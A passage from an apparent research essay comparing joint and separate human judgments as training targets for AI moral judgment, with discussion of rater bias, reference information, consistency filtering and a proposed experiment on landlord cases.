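| Barak-Corren and Bazerman | People | Boxcar dilemmas | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | People and GPT-3.5-Turbo | Replies to everyday instructions | No |
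| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama and Qwen models | Formatting and general chat | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers and eight AI models | Legal documents | No |
| Huo and colleagues | People and six AI models | Recorded speech | No |

Bansal and colleagues asked their judges to consider harmlessness along with accuracy and coherence, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* includes a set of replies about safety, but neither paper reports what happens when a judge compares moral cases. The 35% and 9% flip rates therefore can't be applied precisely to moral advice. They do show a mechanism that could also affect judgments of such advice, since a reply about whether to report a friend can sound confident or flatter the user as easily as a reply about taxes.

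It would be harder to prove that such a feature had distracted the judge. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding for work. Two replies say it was, but one first praises the user for asking. If the criterion is whether the moral verdict is correct, the praise is a distractor and the replies should tie, but the gentler reply may deserve to win if the aim is to help the user apologize. A program could check whether a reply had three paragraphs, but no one can say whether a pairwise preference for the gentler reply is a mistake until the developer decides which criterion the judge should apply.

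## Which judgments should define a moral training target

A developer who has chosen a criterion still has to choose a training target, the set of judgments that a system learns to reproduce or satisfy. On moral questions, the developer could use joint judgments, separate judgments, or separate judgments by people who know something about the usual range of cases. The other main option is to collect both joint and separate judgments and find out why they disagree.

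### What the system will have to do

The choice between joint and separate judgments depends partly on how people will use the system. A user who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for cheating normally sees one reply. If the rater is meant to predict whether this user will find the reply clear or preachy, separate evaluation has the same advantage as with loudspeakers, because the user will never see the rejected reply. A separate rating can also record that every available reply is bad. In addition, AI judges that scored replies one at a time were less easily swayed by tone.

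A user deciding whether to report a friend may see only one reply but still has several options. A rater who reads only the advice to report the friend may not think of talking to the friend first, and so may give a high score to advice that would seem hasty by comparison. Separate ratings are therefore a better guide to how a reply will come across than to whether its advice is right. A developer could ask raters to score these two things separately, and show them the other options before they score the advice.

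Joint judgments have a clearer advantage when the system has to choose, for example by recommending one of several charitable projects. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people who saw only one project rated need at 5.84 for the project farthest from its fundraising goal and 5.59 for the project closest to its goal, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw all the projects rated the same two at 5.92 and 4.70. The separate ratings would therefore be little help to a system that has to send money where people think the need is greatest. But almost all of the change came from the project near its goal, which was rated 0.89 points lower in the joint evaluation although the project was the same. It is unclear from the ratings whether comparison corrected an overestimate of its need or produced an underestimate. A developer could use the joint ratings to rank projects,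 but has less reason to trust them when a donor asks about that project alone.

The third use is to apply one policy to many cases, such as deciding which posts to remove or what penalties to propose. Equal treatment is then a reason to compare the cases. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (2026) supports this for academic promotions. It attributes the reduction to evaluability, since evaluators rely more on stereotypes when they can't tell how good a lone record is. A moderation or penalty system that used separate judgments would have the same problem as the isolated juries.

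Joint judgments carry a different risk. People who compared the boxcar dilemmas became less willing to divert the boxcar, perhaps only because they could not explain a sound distinction between the cases. A policy trained on their answers would apply that change to every similar case. Whoever picks the comparison set can also influence the policy. Global evaluation would reduce this danger but is rarely feasible. Separate judgments avoid it and let people consider details that comparison leads them to neglect.

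### Reference information for a lone judge

Raters may be able to get some of the benefits of comparison without comparing. *General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) explains value sensitivity, which is how differently people react to different values of an attribute they care about, such as income. According to the theory, people can be sensitive to an attribute because they compare values, because they know how the values are distributed, or because they have an innate sense of the attribute, as they do with temperature. Any one of these can be enough. A rater who knows how the sizes of harms are distributed should therefore respond to the size of a harm even when judging one case alone.

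A little knowledge may be enough to remove a reversal between joint and separate evaluation. In Hsee's experiment with CD players, students who saw one player rated how clear an idea they had of what its distortion figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.98 among students who weren't given the market range and 2.53 among those who were. The second group's average was still well below the 3.22 they gave for the number of discs, but the reversal disappeared.

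Suppose a rater has to judge how wrong it was for a landlord to leave tenants without heating for nine days. A developer could give the rater several kinds of information. The figures in this table are invented.

| Information | What the rater could read | Bias it could bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Similar complaints involved 1 to 60 days without heating | One extreme case makes most others look mild |
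| Average | The average was 12 days | Small differences around the average look large |
| Described scale | 3 means brief discomfort, 6 means illness, 9 means lasting injury | The writer of the scale decides how different harms compare |

*SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that extracts one sound, such as a dog's bark, from a recording. Raters judged the system on a scale with written descriptions of the scores. A score of 3 meant that roughly half of the requested sound was present or roughly half of the unwanted sound remained. For a related set of ratings, raters also received recordings that illustrated high and low scores. A developer could do the same with moral cases, though people would find it harder to agree on the examples.

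The average is the riskiest of the three to use alone, because people may respond mainly to which side of it a case falls on, as they did with Jane's exam score. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) offers a model that explains this pattern. In the model, people are unsure how good or bad something is, but can tell whether it is better or worse than something familiar, and they combine this comparison with their rough impression.

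In a simple version, the rater's impression of how serious a wrong is follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the rater knows that a reference case has seriousness r. On learning that the new wrong is worse than the reference case, the rater raises the estimate to

m + s × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (m − r) / s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. Suppose two wrongs each seem to be about a 5 on a 10-point scale, the average case is also a 5, and s is 2. If one wrong is slightly worse than average and the other slightly less bad, the estimates become 6.6 and 3.4, so a trivial difference becomes a gap of 3.2 points. For a more confident rater, with s at 0.5, the estimates would move only to 5.4 and 4.6. The jump is smoother if raters sometimes misjudge which of two close cases is worse, which Dean and colleagues allow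 for in their full model.

Far from the reference point, the model predicts too little sensitivity. Learning that a wrong is worse than one rated 1 raises the first rater's estimate only from 5 to 5.1. A more serious reference case can also raise or lower ratings. More wrongs look mild beside it, but the rating of a wrong that still looks worse rises more. If the reference case is a 7, the rater's estimate rises to about 8.1. A developer could reduce these effects by describing several points on the scale instead of one. Dean and colleagues cite experiments in which comparisons had less effect when people became less uncertain.

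A further problem for moral judgment is that what is usual may not be acceptable. Nine days without heating looks fairly good beside an average of 12, but the tenants are just as cold. A developer who draws the reference information from common practice could teach a system to excuse common wrongs. It would be safer to tell raters how nine days without heating affects people, as well as how often it happens.

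Reference information also can't make up for a case description that omits one of the agent's options, such as saving the second child in Horton's case. This candidate is therefore strongest when a judge who sees only one case lacks a sense of scale, and weakest when the judge doesn't know what else the agent could have done.

### Collecting both kinds of label

Some researchers already collect ratings and comparisons together, though not for moral questions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and artistic conception. They also compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

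The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Average agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and their advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. The number of judgments doesn't fully explain the gap. Each expert compared a painting about 24 times on each quality and rated it only once, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

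Zhao and colleagues then used the comparisons to put the paintings in order and the ratings to fix the scale. They picked out paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, to serve as anchors, and converted each painting's strength in the comparisons, q, into a score:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(aq + b)

The function σ comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the researchers chose a and b to fit the anchors. They estimated the strengths by two methods, and the anchors reduced the average gap between the resulting scores from 0.282 points to 0.157. This shows that the scores depend little on the method, but not that they are right.

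The division of labor between comparisons and ratings is the part most likely to carry over to morality. The experts never compared a landscape with a figure painting, so only the ratings could place the two on a common scale. Comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies leave the same gap, which agreed ratings could fill. But raters who judge moral cases one at a time might all give a fraud and an injury an 8 while scoring each only relative to its own category. Anchors chosen because raters agree on them would then build this incoherence into the scale. To avoid this, a developer would need some comparisons across categories, or a scale with descriptions that cover both.

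Agreement is also a less reliable sign of quality in judgments about moral cases than in judgments about paintings, because raters who agree about a moral case may share a prejudice. When experts agree about brushwork, they have probably noticed the same thing in the painting.

Shi and colleagues collected both kinds of label at once. Raters heard two systems' versions of the same sound side by side, scored each from 1 to 5, and said which they preferred. (According to the paper's design section, raters always stated a preference, but the instructions asked for one only when the scores tied.) Hearing the versions together narrowed the confidence intervals for the difference between systems by up to 20% compared with rating one at a time. Because an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, a 20% reduction means the same precision needs about a third fewer judgments,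 close to the researchers' estimate of 30%. Each item took about two minutes, while a simple comparison took about one.

Raters still gave a version a lower score when they heard it beside a better one, so the researchers advised relying on differences between scores rather than their absolute level. Moral ratings could shift in the same way. A rater might score the landlord more leniently next to one who left tenants without heating for two months.

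Asking for a preference also widened the gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points per item. Raters may have listened more closely, or they may have adjusted their scores to fit the preference they were about to state. Either way, both labels came from people who were comparing, so they aren't evidence of how those people would have judged one version alone. A developer who wants to examine disagreements between joint and separate judgments has to collect the two separately, as Zhao and colleagues did. This roughly doubles the work, and the developer must still decide how to handle the disagreements before there is a training target.

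### Whether a label expresses a preference

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test this assumption before combining labels. They distinguish four kinds of response. A rater may answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. A rater may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, or misread the task. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, which should stay much the same when someone asks again later or in different words.

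The first test used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions are rough because the researchers relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

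The second test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for nearly the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical phrasing.

The less consistent half of raters were also more lenient, with harm ratings averaging about 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors that cancel out would not shift the average this way, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix the problem.

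The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter may favor severe raters whether or not they think more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained system. Their data also consist of single ratings, so the 18.6% doesn't directly measure how often comparison would change a verdict.

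Their distinctions do help interpret a reversal. If the reversal is noise, people should contradict themselves about as often when they answer twice in the same mode as when they switch modes. A constructed preference should be more stable within each mode but change with whatever the display makes easy to notice. Caviola and colleagues describe one form of this, evaluability bias, in which people weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate rather than by criteria they find more relevant on reflection.

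A reversal can also be two sound answers to different questions, as when someone changes their verdict on Horton's bystander after learning about the second child. A filter that treated this person as inconsistent would discard a correct moral distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to stay the same across equivalent conditions. Joint and separate evaluation are equivalent only when the second case doesn't change the agent's options or give the judge relevant information about the first case.

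### A test on moral cases

No published experiment compares all four candidates on moral cases, but existing methods could be combined to do so. Researchers could write several hundred cases about different wrongs, and assign raters at random to versions like these:

| Version | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| Alone | A landlord left tenants without heating for nine days |
| Alone, with reference information | The same, plus an accurate range, average or described scale |
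| Beside another case | The same, next to a landlord who did so for two days, or for 40 |
| With another option | The same, but the landlord could have lent the tenants heaters at no cost |

Every rater would answer the same two questions about the nine-day case: was it wrong, and how wrong, from 0 to 10? Changing the question along with the evaluation mode would repeat a weakness of the neighbour study. The last two versions separate the effect of a companion case that only provides a comparison from the effect of an option that changes what the landlord could have done. If ratings differ greatly between the two-day and 40-day companions, joint judgments depend heavily on who picks the companion. If ratings differ between raters who see the range and raters who see the average, reference information has a similar weakness.

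To measure noise, each rater would judge a case twice in each mode, some weeks apart and among many other cases. Hsee and colleagues warned that judging options one after another is not purely separate evaluation, so the first session should also provide a comparison between people who have seen only one version. Let p be the probability that a person calls the act wrong when it is alone, and q the probability when it is beside another case. If the answers are independent, the chances of a contradiction are

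two separate answers: 2p(1 − p)
two joint answers: 2q(1 − q)
one of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

(p − q)²

which is zero if the mode makes no difference. For example, if p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, people contradict themselves 42% of the time within either mode and 58% of the time across modes. The extra 16 percentage points come from the mode, and the rest is noise. Raters who remember their earlier answers would make this calculation less accurate, which is why the weeks between sessions matter.

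The test should measure shifts in judgment as well as full reversals. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (2025) repeated the experiment with the two programmers and found a weaker effect, without the original reversal. The grading scale may have been the reason, because the experiment kept a 5-point scale while Americans now usually see grades on a 4-point one. The researchers thought changed preferences were a more likely explanation. Raters bring their own reference information to a case, so the test should include a question about what they think is normal.

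The test needs some cases with answers that almost everyone accepts, so that it can detect mistakes as well as changes. In one pair, a landlord could harm the same tenants as another landlord plus 20 more, with everything else equal. Other pairs could differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether a robbery victim was in his regular store. A good target should reflect the extra victims but not the choice of store.

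On the contested cases, raters would see their own conflicting answers and say whether they stand by one, both or neither, and why. Half would first imagine seeing each case alone. Hsee and Zhang's chocolate experiment suggests that imagining this may not fully reproduce how people judge a case they see alone, so the researchers should also ask people who have seen only one case whether they accept the reasons that others gave.

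These results would favor different targets:

| Result | Target it favors |
|---|---|
| Joint answers get the agreed cases right more often and barely depend on the companion | Joint judgments |
| Separate answers do as well, and comparison adds irrelevant preferences | Separate judgments |
| Reference information corrects separate answers, whichever accurate form it takes | Separate judgments with reference information |
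| People keep both answers and can name a relevant difference between the questions | Both, with a record of the question each answers |

Finally, the researchers would train a reward model on each target and test every model on new cases in every mode. Testing in only one mode could favor the labels collected in that mode, as happened with comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' study. If a model did well on the agreed cases but gave the landlord a different verdict whenever his neighbour was worse, its developers would know which of its judgments not to use for setting penalties.
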